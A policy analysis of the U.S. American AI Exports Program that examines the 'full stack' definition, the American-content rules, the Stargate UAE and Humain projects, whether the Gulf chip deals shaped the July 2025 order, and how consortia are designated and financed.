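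Other sources divide the AI stack differently. Compared with the order, the Action Plan's list adds standards as a separate item and leaves out data and security. An analyst at the Atlantic Council wrote that most definitions use infrastructure, data, development, deployment and application, and suggested adding monitoring and governance as a sixth layer. The order mentions governance models as something America should spread, but does not require a consortium to supply any.

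The full stack also leaves out electricity, although spare energy was much of the Gulf's appeal. Consortia may describe their energy needs in their proposals, but they don't have to.

The layers are also broad. In October 2025 the International Trade Administration (ITA) published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) asking whether the layers needed clarifying and what difficulties a consortium might have in covering all five. The notice drew 238 comments. In its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the ITA responded by promising to interpret the layers "expansively". A company can satisfy the hardware layer with a cloud service, without shipping any servers.

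Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia that Commerce named in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, described the package as running on the company's own cloud architecture, with data management by Informatica, AI models from Salesforce and others, and a platform for AI agents on top. It closely resembles the software Salesforce already sells to companies and governments. The package meets the official definition of a full stack, which a shipment of 100,000 chips to Abu Dhabi does not.

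### Chip sales, cloud regions and model licences

Most AI exports cover only one or two layers. Three common kinds are easy to confuse with a full stack:

- In a chip sale, the foreign buyer receives the processors and usually owns them. This covers part of the hardware layer. The buyer decides which models to run, within the terms of any export licence.
- A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a cloud company serves customers in one area. When an American company opens one abroad, it rents out computing power and normally keeps control of the chips. This covers the hardware layer, much of the security and often access to some models. Amazon's planned AI Zone in Riyadh is close to this type.
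- A model licence gives a customer the right to use a model, usually over a network. The chips may be in another country, and no hardware has to cross a border. An application such as a chatbot often comes with it.

A full-stack package would combine all of these with the data tools. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* define it as "every layer needed to deliver a complete AI solution to a foreign buyer".

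That definition covers what sellers must offer, but buyers may take much less. A "pre-set" consortium, which makes a standing offer to foreign markets, must cover all five layers, but ITA accepts that an individual sale may involve only some of them. An "on-demand" consortium, which forms around one foreign project, needs only the layers that the project requires. A foreign government could therefore choose a full-stack package from Washington's list and buy only servers. If most deals turn out that way, the programme will in practice have promoted chip and cloud sales rather than full-stack exports.

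The Qatar agreement of November 2026 is a useful comparison because it came after the programme was running. The U.S. Department of Commerce called it an "SI Partnership", but said its purpose was to allow the export of "tens of billions of dollars of advanced American semiconductors". Most of the chips are for US operators, so the deal is more than a chip sale, but it still mainly covers the first layer.

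### What makes a stack American

The parts of an AI system rarely all come from one country. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. The International Trade Administration (ITA) had to decide how much foreign content a system could include and still count as American.

Under the best-known test, ITA presumes that a package meets the American-content part of its assessment if at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware layer is "U.S. content". Meeting this threshold does not guarantee selection. Falling below it does not automatically disqualify a proposal, though Commerce may ask the consortium to make changes.

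Similar thresholds existed long before the AI programme. When American companies bid for foreign contracts, the International Trade Administration presumes that helping them is in the national interest if American content reaches 50 per cent. Its trade mission rules accept goods made abroad under an American company's name if at least 51 per cent of their value is American, so the place of final manufacture is not the only thing that counts.

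The American content of a Taiwanese-made chip depends on how it is calculated. According to OIT (2019), the trade office of the US Small Business Administration, the Commerce Department's export service took the price of a product as it leaves the factory and subtracted the value that foreign sources contributed. Suppose an American company sells a chip for $30,000, and $10,000 of that goes to foreign manufacturers and suppliers. The American content is $20,000, or 67 per cent, even if every step of production took place in Asia, because the designer's profit counts as American value.

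ITA's call for proposals refers to the export service's definition, but a footnote describes American content as value from "U.S.-based manufacturing", including American parts, assembly and related services. On a strict reading, a chip might score far below 51 per cent if its design doesn't count as a related service, while a generous reading would let most Nvidia systems pass easily. The difference matters because chips and servers are usually the most expensive items in the layer.

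The test also applies to the layer as a whole. American cloud services can raise the average, while a data centre built by a local company with local labour would lower it if the consortium's package includes the building.

For models, the owner of the intellectual property must be at least 51 per cent American, in both ownership and control. A foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may still qualify if an American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. ITA excludes models from "countries of concern", a group in American law that includes China, even if their weights are open.

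The requirements for data, security and applications are much lighter. Suppliers only have to be free of ownership or control by a country of concern, so a French or Emirati company could provide all three. The ban on countries of concern covers members, subcontractors and local partners throughout the package. But ITA tells consortia to disclose any hardware from such countries, which implies that some Chinese components can remain.

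Every consortium also needs an American leader, called the anchor member, with its main place of business in the United States. The American subsidiary of a foreign parent does not qualify.

There is no nationality test for the data centre's owner. Companies have to explain who will build, own and operate it. ITA asked in October 2025 whether it should favour some ownership models, but in the end it left the choice open. A foreign owner is a problem only if it supplies the largest share of the hardware layer by value, in which case the package needs an exception. Commerce can grant one case by case to a "National Champion Enterprise". The same exception can cover a foreign company that supplies the models.

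The exception fits G42 and Humain well, but it applies only in each company's home country. Under this provision, Humain could be the main hardware supplier in a package for Saudi Arabia but not in one for Egypt.

### Stargate UAE and Humain, layer by layer

Both projects began before the order, and their partners did not design them to meet its definition. The table shows who would fill each layer, and for Stargate UAE it describes the plan. "Control" means day-to-day control and excludes Washington's power over export licences.

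| Layer | Project | Supplier | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Stargate UAE | Nvidia chips, Cisco networking, G42 buildings, Oracle cloud | G42 owns the buildings; ownership of the chips is not fully public | G42 runs the buildings; OpenAI and Oracle run the computing |
| Hardware | Humain | Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco | Humain, partly through a joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Humain, except at Amazon's AI Zone |
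| Data | Stargate UAE | No main supplier announced | Probably each customer | Probably each customer |
| Data | Humain | Humain for its own models; customers for theirs | Humain and its customers | Humain and its customers |
| Models | Stargate UAE | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Models | Humain | Humain and partners such as xAI and Luma AI | Each developer | Humain for its own models; partners for theirs |
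| Security | Stargate UAE | Cisco, G42 and the American operators | Not public | Shared between G42 and the operators, with government audits |
| Security | Humain | Not fully public | Not public | Humain, under American reporting conditions |
| Applications | Stargate UAE | OpenAI, with ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Applications | Humain | Humain and companies such as Adobe | Each developer | Each developer |

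Stargate UAE comes closer to an American stack. American companies would supply the chips, the cloud, the model and the best-known application. OpenAI would keep control of its models and could change or withdraw them remotely.

It is unclear who owns the chips. Both G42 and American companies have export approvals for the UAE, so the cluster may end up with more than one owner. If G42 owned most of the servers and rented them to OpenAI and Oracle, it could count as the largest hardware supplier, and a package built on the cluster would need the exception for national champions. If the American companies owned the servers, G42 would contribute mainly the buildings, and the cluster could qualify under the ordinary rules, even though the machines and the people running them might be the same.

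Humain is harder to classify. It has something in every layer, but it assembles the stack itself, choosing among American suppliers. The official programme instead assumes that an American company leads, with foreign companies as members or local partners. Humain's cloud service runs on American chips, but it could also compete with the American companies that Washington is promoting.

The clearest departures from an American stack are in the model layer. Humain has its own Arabic-language model, ALLaM, which began at the Saudi government's data and AI authority and now powers the company's chatbot. The UAE has several models of its own. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models. A G42 company created Jais, an Arabic and English model, with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras.

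ALLaM would fail the ordinary ownership test because a Saudi state company controls it, though Humain could offer it in Saudi Arabia under the national champion exception. Falcon might have an easier route. Its developers have released its weights, so an American company could deploy and support it as part of a package for any country, and that package would officially count as American even though its central model is Emirati.

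Chinese technology is harder to keep out of this layer than out of the hardware. In September 2025, G42 and the same Abu Dhabi university released a reasoning model called K2 Think. They built its first version on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. ITA bars open-weight models developed by Chinese companies, but its call for proposals does not specify how to treat an Emirati model built on a Chinese one. Some companies in Saudi Arabia openly use DeepSeek, which shows that customers there can run Chinese models regardless of which hardware Washington has approved.

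Data is the layer with the least public detail in both projects. The partners have said a great deal about power capacity and chips but very little about who will prepare Emirati or Saudi records for use in AI, perhaps because customers will do that work themselves. Local companies also have an obvious advantage in this work, since they know the language and the law, and governments are often reluctant to hand such records to foreigners.

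Security is more developed, but its purpose differs from the one in the order. The order calls for protection of AI models and systems, which mainly benefits the buyer. The Gulf commitments on diversion and unauthorised access also protect the United States against its own customers. A data centre could be well protected against hackers and still not satisfy US officials about who its users are.

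Stargate UAE's application layer includes a consumer product. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the UAE would make ChatGPT available nationwide. But people in the UAE do not need a gigawatt of computing power in Abu Dhabi to use a chatbot, and the American operators plan to serve customers across the region. The UAE is largely the host of an American computing business, whereas the hospital or ministry that the order seems to be written for would be the final customer.

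## Whether the Gulf deals shaped the July 2025 policy

President Trump signed the order on AI exports ten weeks after his Gulf tour, so it is tempting to see the deals as its template. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, thought the order looked like an attempt to generalise them (IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*). Whether that is right depends on what "template" means. It could be:

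- an inspiration, which prompts officials to write a broader policy
- a prototype, which later agreements should improve on
- a standard form, which officials can reuse with another country by changing the names and numbers.

Whether the Gulf deals inspired the July 2025 policy is a separate question from whether they are a useful prototype. Officials can take inspiration from a deal even if no other country could meet its terms. Only events before 23 July 2025 could have influenced the Action Plan and the order.

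### The case for inspiration

The argument has four premises:

1. The deals came before the policy.
2. Some of the same officials worked on both.
3. They described both in the same language.
4. The deals and the order have features in common.

All four are at least partly true, but they would also be true if the officials had held these ideas before the deals and applied them in the Gulf first.

The July policy was published after the Gulf deals, but both the work on it and its main reasoning predated them. Trump commissioned the Action Plan on 23 January 2025 from Sacks, Michael Kratsios (the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) and the national security adviser. In early May, before the Gulf tour, Kratsios called for the rest of the world to run on "an AI stack that is ours", from chips to models and applications, in a conference interview transcribed in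 the Milken Institute's *AI's Horizon* (2025). He complained that Biden's export controls had kept American chips from partners and allies, and predicted that China would offer Huawei's chips together with DeepSeek's models as soon as it could make enough chips.

Some of the same officials were involved in both the Gulf deals and the July 2025 policy. Sacks promoted the deals and helped to prepare the Action Plan, while Lutnick championed the Emirati agreement and later took charge of the exports programme. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, explained the Emirati deal and previewed the Action Plan in a technology talk show interview on 19 May, according to TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025). But this overlap could equally mean that the deals and the policy came from the same outlook, not that one shaped the other.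 In June 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations read the deals as expressing views that Sacks and Vice President JD Vance had already put forward.

Officials promoted the Gulf deals and the July policy in similar language, but the deals don't have to be the source of it, since Kratsios had used much the same wording before the tour. In May, Sacks argued that the Gulf sales would "cement American technology as the global standard", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Lutnick spoke in Abu Dhabi of extending the "American tech stack" to a strategic partner. In July, Kratsios said he wanted "the entire world" on an American stack, a remark CSET quotes from Bloomberg. At the signing, Trump promised to "get the entire world running on the backbone of American technology" (VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*).

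The debate over the Gulf deals may have supplied an argument for the wider export policy. In mid-July, Combs (2025) reported in *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'* that Sacks had dismissed fears of smuggling under the Gulf agreements by saying that people imagined chips as diamonds in a briefcase, when they were more like mainframe computers. Two weeks later, Kratsios used almost the same comparison to defend chip exports in general, at an event the Center for Strategic and International Studies published as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).

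The deals and the order share mostly broad features. Both promote several layers of American technology, keep export controls in force and are meant to leave less room for Chinese suppliers. Any plan to sell American AI abroad would probably do the same. The word "consortium" is a more specific match, since the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in May that G42 would lead one to build AI infrastructure "in the UAE and globally". But G42 is Emirati, and the exports programme's rules require an American leader.

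### What officials said about a connection

No official is known to have said publicly that the Gulf deals inspired the order. The closest statement from before July 2025 comes from Krishnan's interview, in which, according to TBPN Digest's summary, the Emirati deal "is described as a template for similar partnerships to follow". That is the summary's wording, and the word "template" does not appear in the transcript excerpts in Zero Hedge's *David Sacks' Lieutenant Explains The Real Reason*. In those excerpts Krishnan calls the agreement "the first AI acceleration partnership", which implies that he expected more. Even the summary's stronger wording concerns further agreements between governments, not a programme for packages put together by companies.

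Lutnick came closer to generalising from the Gulf. *US to provide AI chips to allies with oversight, Commerce's Lutnick says* (Dress, 2025) reports that he told a Senate subcommittee on 4 June 2025 that allies could have advanced chips as long as American operators had oversight. *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (TrendForce, 2025) adds that the operators would be approved American cloud and data centre companies. Less than three weeks after the Abu Dhabi announcement, one of its main terms had become a proposed condition for every ally. This is good evidence that the Gulf deals influenced the licensing rule BIS had promised in place of the Diffusion Rule, but the exports order contains no such condition.

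Members of Congress also expected more deals to follow. On 27 June John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), wrote to Lutnick about "similar agreements with other partners", copying in Kratsios. Moolenaar treated the Emirati deal as a prototype. He proposed keeping all training of frontier models in the United States and limiting computing power rather than the number of chips, because each generation is more powerful. Under his proposal, richer partners could match their data centres with American ones, while others might mine rare earths or make components.

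Three weeks later, six days before the order, eight House Republicans urged Lutnick to build on the momentum of the Middle East deals with "a stable exporting structure" (Alford (2025), in *Alford Letter to Secretary Lutnick re AI*). They wanted security checks on technology for training frontier models and no return to national caps. Their letter, like Moolenaar's, was mainly about conditions for access to American technology. Neither letter called for government finance for full-stack packages, which became the core of the order.

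Once the Action Plan appeared in July 2025, officials used it to support the existing deals. On the day it was published, the Emirati ambassador said that the UAE was ready to "fast track" its partnership with Washington (The National (2025)). In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce justified the chip approvals for G42 and Humain as "consistent with" the plan. According to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs (2026)), Sacks said in March 2026 that the decision to sell chips to the UAE was a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard. He made this claim with hindsight, and it concerns the deal's effect on the market.

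### What the order leaves out

The order does not name any Gulf state. It also starts from company proposals, whereas in Abu Dhabi the two governments agreed on a framework and the companies worked within it. The order sets no limit on chips and does not require the buyer to invest in the United States.

The order's lack of a ceiling is only weak evidence that the Gulf deals did not inspire it, because such limits belong in export licences. The financing terms are stronger evidence. In the Gulf deals, the partner pays for the data centres and also promises to invest in America. The order instead offers American loans, guarantees and insurance to support the sale, and an official trying to repeat the Gulf deals would be unlikely to start by offering the buyer credit.

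The two policies were also aimed at different customers. Asked at the CSIS event what problem the order was meant to solve, given the strong demand for American technology, Kratsios described a technology minister who wants AI for the country's citizens but is not used to choosing among competing suppliers of cloud services, models and applications. A ready-made package would make the choice easier. That description does not seem to fit the UAE, which has had an AI minister since 2017 and has G42 to assemble its systems.

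Dean Ball, the order's primary staff author, gave a fuller account after leaving government, in *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that the main purpose was to get AI data centres built abroad while American companies still had the lead. The market alone might not build them in some important countries, or not soon enough. Other countries wanted small data centres within their borders for sensitive public services, but these centres are uneconomic without cheap finance. Neither problem is typical of the Gulf, where money is plentiful and the planned sites are huge.

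Ball also said the order asks for a full stack because he worried that Washington might subsidise a data centre abroad and then see the buyer run Chinese models on it, which he considered a strategic loss. The Gulf deals leave that possibility open, as Saudi companies' use of DeepSeek shows. The full-stack requirement could therefore be a correction to the Gulf approach, though Ball did not present it as one.

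IAPS also qualified its own comparison, noting that Washington has much less to bargain with in countries where chips need no licence than it had in the Gulf, because American companies can export to those countries without joining the programme.

### Earlier models for exporting technology

Kratsios traced the export idea to his travels during Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade governments around the world to replace equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He believed that the Western alternatives were better, but governments did not want to buy them because the United States could not offer an attractive package with financing. When asked about the order's purpose, he described this experience and did not mention the Gulf.

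Huawei's foreign sales are part of what China calls the Digital Silk Road, the technology side of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Chinese companies build networks and data centres abroad, often with state loans. In that answer, Kratsios accepted the interviewer's comparison with the complete, ready-to-use systems that China sells, though he did not name the Digital Silk Road. The order resembles this model more than it resembles the Gulf deals, because it combines a package from several companies with public finance.

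American export financing also has a long history. Kratsios said that the US Export-Import Bank and the development finance agency already knew how to fund planes and ports, and that the task was to get them to fund AI the same way. IAPS calculated that the Export-Import Bank could have $135 billion in loans outstanding but was using only $34.1 billion of that.

Ball named a company programme, OpenAI for Countries, as the closest to what he had in mind. Under it, OpenAI and its partners offer to build data centres with foreign governments and help to fund local start-ups. OpenAI launched the programme about a week before Trump's Gulf tour. Ball wrote that OpenAI had anticipated the order before anyone outside the White House knew it was "in the works", which suggests that drafting had begun before the deals. OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first partnership under the programme, so the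 order and the Emirati project may resemble each other because both resemble OpenAI for Countries.

The security side of the Gulf deals goes back to Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024. Chavez describes a binding contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is between the two companies. It provides for financial penalties, arbitration in London and a joint compliance committee that is supposed to meet every quarter. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's data centres, under the conditions of the American export licence. G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, although the contract did not require it. The US government had thus tried having an American company run its cloud in Emirati data centres a year before Trump's visit.

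### The deals as a prototype

Chavez's *U.S. AI Statecraft* makes the most detailed case for the deals as prototypes. It describes them as some of the July policy's "most concrete expressions to date", but does not argue that they caused it. In Chavez's view, the Gulf states were early partners because they had money, centralised governments that could decide quickly, and a strategic position between the United States and China. Their data centres combine local ownership with American control of important parts, such as the cloud or the supply of chips. If Washington built security and transparency requirements into that arrangement, it could reuse them in other countries, including non-democracies.

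Chavez makes this conditional on better oversight and identifies six gaps:

- **Control of infrastructure.** The host country's legal power over locally owned buildings could outweigh whatever influence Washington expected to have.
- **Enforcement.** No American agency monitors how buyers use AI technology across all the foreign projects. Officials rely on cancelling licences, which is costly and comes after the damage.
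- **Drift.** An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each step looks minor, but the result is a site that American officials never assessed as a whole.
- **Leakage and different norms.** Chips or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could reach China. Even without a leak, a partner could use its models in ways that Washington opposes.
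- **Dependence.** American companies that rely on Gulf money might favour Gulf customers or avoid raising human rights.
- **Fragmentation.** Control differs from project to project, and Washington can see less of what happens where no American company runs the systems.

The order did little about most of these. It made a committee responsible for coordinating diplomacy and finance, but assigned nobody to monitor the technology once it was in use.

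Chavez mainly recommends public rules on access. Officials would consider a country's alignment with the United States and the strength of its institutions, along with the project's size and intended use. Close allies with a proven record would get access by default, and other countries would face tighter conditions. The safeguards would have three layers: a standard agreement between governments, advance vetting of data centres by BIS, and company contracts like the one between Microsoft and G42. Vetting could be compulsory for the largest or riskiest projects, and close allies might eventually run it jointly with Washington.

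Chavez's other two recommendations are more specialists at BIS and the State Department, with AI officers in important embassies, and an international forum where trusted countries could coordinate investment and share security practices.

Chavez warns repeatedly that slow decisions will drive buyers to Chinese suppliers, but the plan's new rules, agreements and vetting would take time to set up. G42 waited six months for its approval even without them. Chavez proposes introducing basic safeguards first and refining them later. That seems workable for a small project, but drift is a risk because officials approve a project at the start and do not review it again.

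Washington has since filled some of the gaps by reaching an AI agreement with Saudi Arabia and setting security conditions for the chips it approved in November 2025. But those conditions remain secret, and the UAE gained its favourable export status in July 2026, only two months after the first chips arrived under its deal. That left little time to build the compliance record that Chavez would require.

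### The deals as a standard form

In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) of the Middle East Institute took a more favourable view, calling the November approvals a "blueprint for any nation" that wants its own AI infrastructure. Soliman thought the legal route they opened mattered more than the modest number of chips, and that the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could use the same "plug-and-play" framework to connect to American technology.

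Chavez and Soliman agree that Washington should turn the deals into clear standards, but they differ on how far it has done so. Soliman treats the approvals as a framework that other countries can already use, but a government cannot adopt security terms that Washington has not published. Money is a larger problem than the missing terms. Chavez concedes in a footnote that the approach may not work elsewhere, because few governments have such large sovereign wealth funds or can commit billions within months. Soliman does not say who would pay in East Africa. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggests that the Gulf states could, as G42 did when it invested in Kenya with Microsoft. The UAE would then be supplying the money, so Kenya would not be copying the Emirati bargain.

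The Commerce Department did consider turning the deals into a general rule. On 5 March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a draft with requirements that rose with the size of the purchase:

- Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitored them and the buyer used software that prevented their connection into larger clusters.
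- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government to Washington, which Saudi Arabia had already had to give.
- Installations of up to 200,000 could also involve visits from American export control officials.
- For 200,000 or more, Washington might require investment in American data centres or security guarantees.

The department responded publicly that its "historic Middle East agreements" had advanced exports and that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach". This is the clearest official statement that the deals were a model. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion but feared that Washington would use its broad licence requirements to extract concessions from allies.

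Eight days later the department withdrew the draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". A former official told Freifeld that it probably did so because of disagreement within the administration. On 16 March, three days after the withdrawal, the department announced its call for proposals from company consortia (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026)). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the chip rule and the exports programme as separate, parallel initiatives. The Gulf terms had appeared in the chip rule, so the exports programme went ahead without them.

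The United States has nevertheless repeated most of the Emirati terms with one other country, in its November 2026 deal with Qatar, so officials evidently did not need a general rule to do so. But Qatar is also a rich Gulf monarchy with a large sovereign wealth fund, which makes it an easy place to repeat them.

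## How the American AI Exports Program promotes sales

In the Gulf deals, American companies already had willing buyers but needed permission to sell. Nvidia wanted to supply G42 and Humain, and both could pay, but it could not ship the chips until BIS approved. The American AI Exports Program promotes sales by helping American companies find foreign customers and win contracts. Officials can introduce a company to a minister, argue for its bid and direct it to a government lender, but the company still needs any required export license.

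A sale may need permission, promotion, both or neither. Humain needed permission to buy its chips but no promotion, because Nvidia had already signed it as a customer in May 2025. An American software company that sells to the British government usually needs neither. A company that hopes to sell a data centre full of advanced chips to a ministry in Jakarta may need both, from two agencies of the same department.

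Most of the promotional tools are older than the programme. The International Trade Administration (ITA) explained that the programme adds to the work of the US and Foreign Commercial Service, whose trade officers work in embassies, and the Advocacy Center, which lobbies foreign governments on behalf of American bidders. The main addition is an official list of AI packages, which American diplomats can show to foreign buyers as a "menu". Commerce is also setting up an office to handle applications, first called the National AI Center. The ITA's *National SI Center* (2026) page calls it the main national gateway for AI exports.

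### From the order to the call for proposals

Commerce announced the programme on 21 October 2025, the deadline set by Executive Order 14320. About a week later it published a request for information in the Federal Register, with 28 questions for companies, possible buyers and anyone else interested.

ITA asked whether each consortium should have a lead company, and it later required one. It also asked whether to encourage "modularity", meaning packages that buyers can take in parts, and the on-demand phase now allows such bids. Other questions asked which countries should have priority and whether to create a "trusted partner" scheme for foreign governments and companies. The call for proposals includes neither idea and lets applicants choose their markets.

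The International Trade Administration (ITA) extended the consultation on 17 November because companies asked for more time to answer, according to its *Press Releases* (2025) page. Commerce announced the call for proposals four months later. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes marred by confusion. Applications opened on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June.

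### Eligibility and selection

The call sought pre-set consortia, which make a standing offer to foreign markets. The International Trade Administration requires no particular legal form or minimum number of members. The largest supplier by value in each of the five layers must belong to the consortium, but one member can supply several layers, so a single large company can apparently apply more or less alone. A company can also join several consortia and play a different role in each. Competitors who team up remain subject to antitrust law, and applicants bear their own costs.

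Besides passing the tests of ownership and American content, the lead company must have experience of selling abroad and be able to manage work in several countries. The consortium does not need a customer. In addition to what the order already required, such as a target market and an operating plan, its proposal has to cover:

- the foreign competitors in the target market, and how the sale would serve American interests
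- the privacy and security measures, and the American or comparable cybersecurity standards they would meet
- any products, destinations or users that might raise export control problems.

Letters of intent from buyers are optional.

Commerce then consults the other agencies that the order names. Officials consider whether the proposal follows the rules, how far it would advance the order's aims, what risks it poses to national security and how good its cybersecurity is. They can weigh these considerations differently across proposals and markets, and do not use a fixed scoring system.

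There is also no limit on the number of packages. Commerce promised to designate every proposal it found to be in the national interest, so applicants were not competing with one another. This spares Washington from choosing between two American cloud companies, for example, but it makes the list less useful to a buyer. A health ministry can infer that a designated package has passed a review in Washington, but it still has to find out which package would serve its hospitals best. Without published scores, outsiders also cannot easily tell why one application succeeded and another did not.

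### What designation brings

A designated consortium can receive four kinds of support:

- **Advocacy.** Officials introduce it to foreign governments and may back it in a particular competition.
- **Publicity.** It can present its package at programme events.
- **Priority licence review.** BIS may look at its export applications sooner.
- **Financing referrals.** Commerce can pass its projects to federal lenders and insurers with priority.

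ITA promises "one or more" of these forms of support, and only when officials consider it in the American interest. It does not guarantee a licence, loan, insurance, customer or any particular form of advocacy. Commerce can also support a different designated consortium, or a company outside the programme, in the same market.

BIS cannot begin priority licence review in earnest until there is a buyer, because it needs to know who will receive and use the chips. ITA therefore collects preliminary information at the application stage to save time later.

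How much this priority matters depends on the country and on who owns the equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended licence requirements to Indonesia and four other countries and lets the Commerce Secretary add more. It exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent if they meet reporting conditions. An American cloud company could therefore put its own servers in Jakarta without this licence, but an Indonesian company buying the same servers would need one. Priority is therefore more useful to a consortium that sells to local owners.

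### Federal finance

A financing referral sends a project to the right agency, which then applies its own legal powers and lending standards. Suppose a government with little money wants a $200 million data centre for its hospitals and tax office. The US Trade and Development Agency could pay for a study of whether the project makes sense. The Export-Import Bank could lend to the buyer or guarantee a commercial bank's loan, repaying the bank if the buyer defaulted. The International Development Finance Corporation could invest in the company that owns the building, or insure it against losses from war or expropriation.

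Based on figures from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Export-Import Bank could lend roughly $100 billion more before reaching its ceiling, so lending capacity does not seem to be the main obstacle. It may be harder to find projects that meet the agencies' standards. AI chips are also awkward to lend against because they wear out in a few years, whereas the ports that the agencies are used to financing last for decades. With a ten-year loan, the buyer could still be paying for the first set of chips when it needed a third. A lender could shorten the loan or finance only the building and power supply, but the buyer would then have to find more money early on, which is difficult for a poor country.

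### The first 33 packages

The International Trade Administration announced on 6 July 2026 that it had received 78 applications to the program (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, said this was three times the department's internal estimate, which must have been about 26. The news agency IANS also reported that officials had warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for their growing commercial diplomacy work (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

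Fogel's comparison shows strong interest among American companies. It is much weaker evidence of foreign demand, because applicants did not need a buyer and had little to lose by asking for government help.

Commerce designated 33 packages on 16 November, equal to 42 per cent of the number of applications. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 lead companies, several of which lead more than one consortium. They include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. These are large businesses that already sell abroad, as the eligibility rules more or less require.

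Commerce may still approve some of the other 45 applications, since Stan described the 33 as the first group. A rejected consortium can also revise its proposal and apply again.

The review took longer than Commerce had planned. The department aimed to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. An application that arrived complete on the last day, 30 June, should have received a decision by about 19 September, eight weeks before the announcement. Some decisions may still have been on time, because the 60 days begin only once Commerce considers an application complete. The most likely reasons for the delay are the unexpected number of applications and the shortage of staff.

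The program took almost 16 months from the order to produce a list of packages. The first Nvidia chips under the Emirati deal reached the UAE within 12 months of the announcement in Abu Dhabi, even though a dispute over investment held up G42's approval for half of that time. The Emirati deal already had a buyer, a supplier and a site, and the two governments were negotiating about one country. The program is a standing offer to the whole world, so it needs general rules first, and then each consortium has to find customers.

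### Salesforce's package, from application to buyer

Designation can help a company that already sells to governments, such as Salesforce. According to Stan, Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Kendall Collins, who runs Missionforce, the company's government cloud business, leads its bid.

Salesforce had to apply by 30 June 2026 with a plan that covered all five layers. Commerce then checked that the application was complete, consulted the other departments and designated the package on 16 November. The company announced its selection three days later. So far it has gained an official endorsement and a place among the packages the program promotes abroad.

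The next steps depend on a foreign customer. Suppose a finance ministry wants AI agents to answer taxpayers' questions. An American trade officer could show the ministry several packages, including Salesforce's, and arrange a meeting. If the ministry held a competition, Salesforce could ask Washington to support its bid. The ministry would compare prices, check where its citizens' data would go and negotiate a contract with Salesforce, which would be the seller rather than the American government.

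Advocacy is likely to be the most useful benefit for this package, while licence review and finance would probably matter less. If Salesforce ran the service on existing data centres, nobody would have to ship advanced chips to the ministry. A government that pays for software by subscription also needs a large loan less than one that is building a data centre. Licence review and finance would be more useful to a consortium that planned to sell servers to a state-owned company in Thailand.

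On 15 October, a month before its designation, Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement with a similar customer, HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority. The contract could last 15 years and be worth up to £2 billion, or about £133 million a year. Salesforce is to combine the authority's older systems on one platform and supply AI-assisted tools for its staff. Designation cannot have caused this earlier deal, though American diplomats may have helped in some way, since the Advocacy Center also supports companies outside the programme.

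No sale through the programme appears to have been reported by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the programme doesn't promote sales, because less than three weeks had passed since the first designations and governments often take many months to choose a supplier.

### Bids for a single foreign project

The second phase, for on-demand consortia, opened on 30 November 2026. If a government already has a data centre and wants models and security software, a consortium can now bid for those two layers alone.

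This is a considerable change from the order, which required every proposal to include a full-stack package. It also makes the programme more practical, because many governments already have cloud contracts or rules that keep certain data with local companies. Buying all five layers could require them to replace systems that work.

The drawback is that Washington gives up some of its influence over the rest of the system. If an on-demand consortium sells only servers, the buyer could run Chinese models on them, which Ball had wanted the full-stack requirement to prevent. Commerce could ask about the missing layers before it supports a bid, and would have more reason to do so when the buyer wants a federal loan.

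On-demand bids also make it easier for officials to judge whether American support would change the result. A pre-set consortium can name the whole world as its market, but an on-demand bid concerns a particular project, so officials can talk to the buyer and perhaps compare the bid with a rival offer.

### Whether the sales would have happened anyway

In June 2026, Winter-Levy and Tawil objected that the programme might claim credit for deals that companies would have made without it. Economists use the term "additionality" for the sales or other benefits that would not have happened without a programme. If designated consortia sold $10 billion of AI abroad and would have sold $9 billion without the programme, its additionality would be $1 billion.

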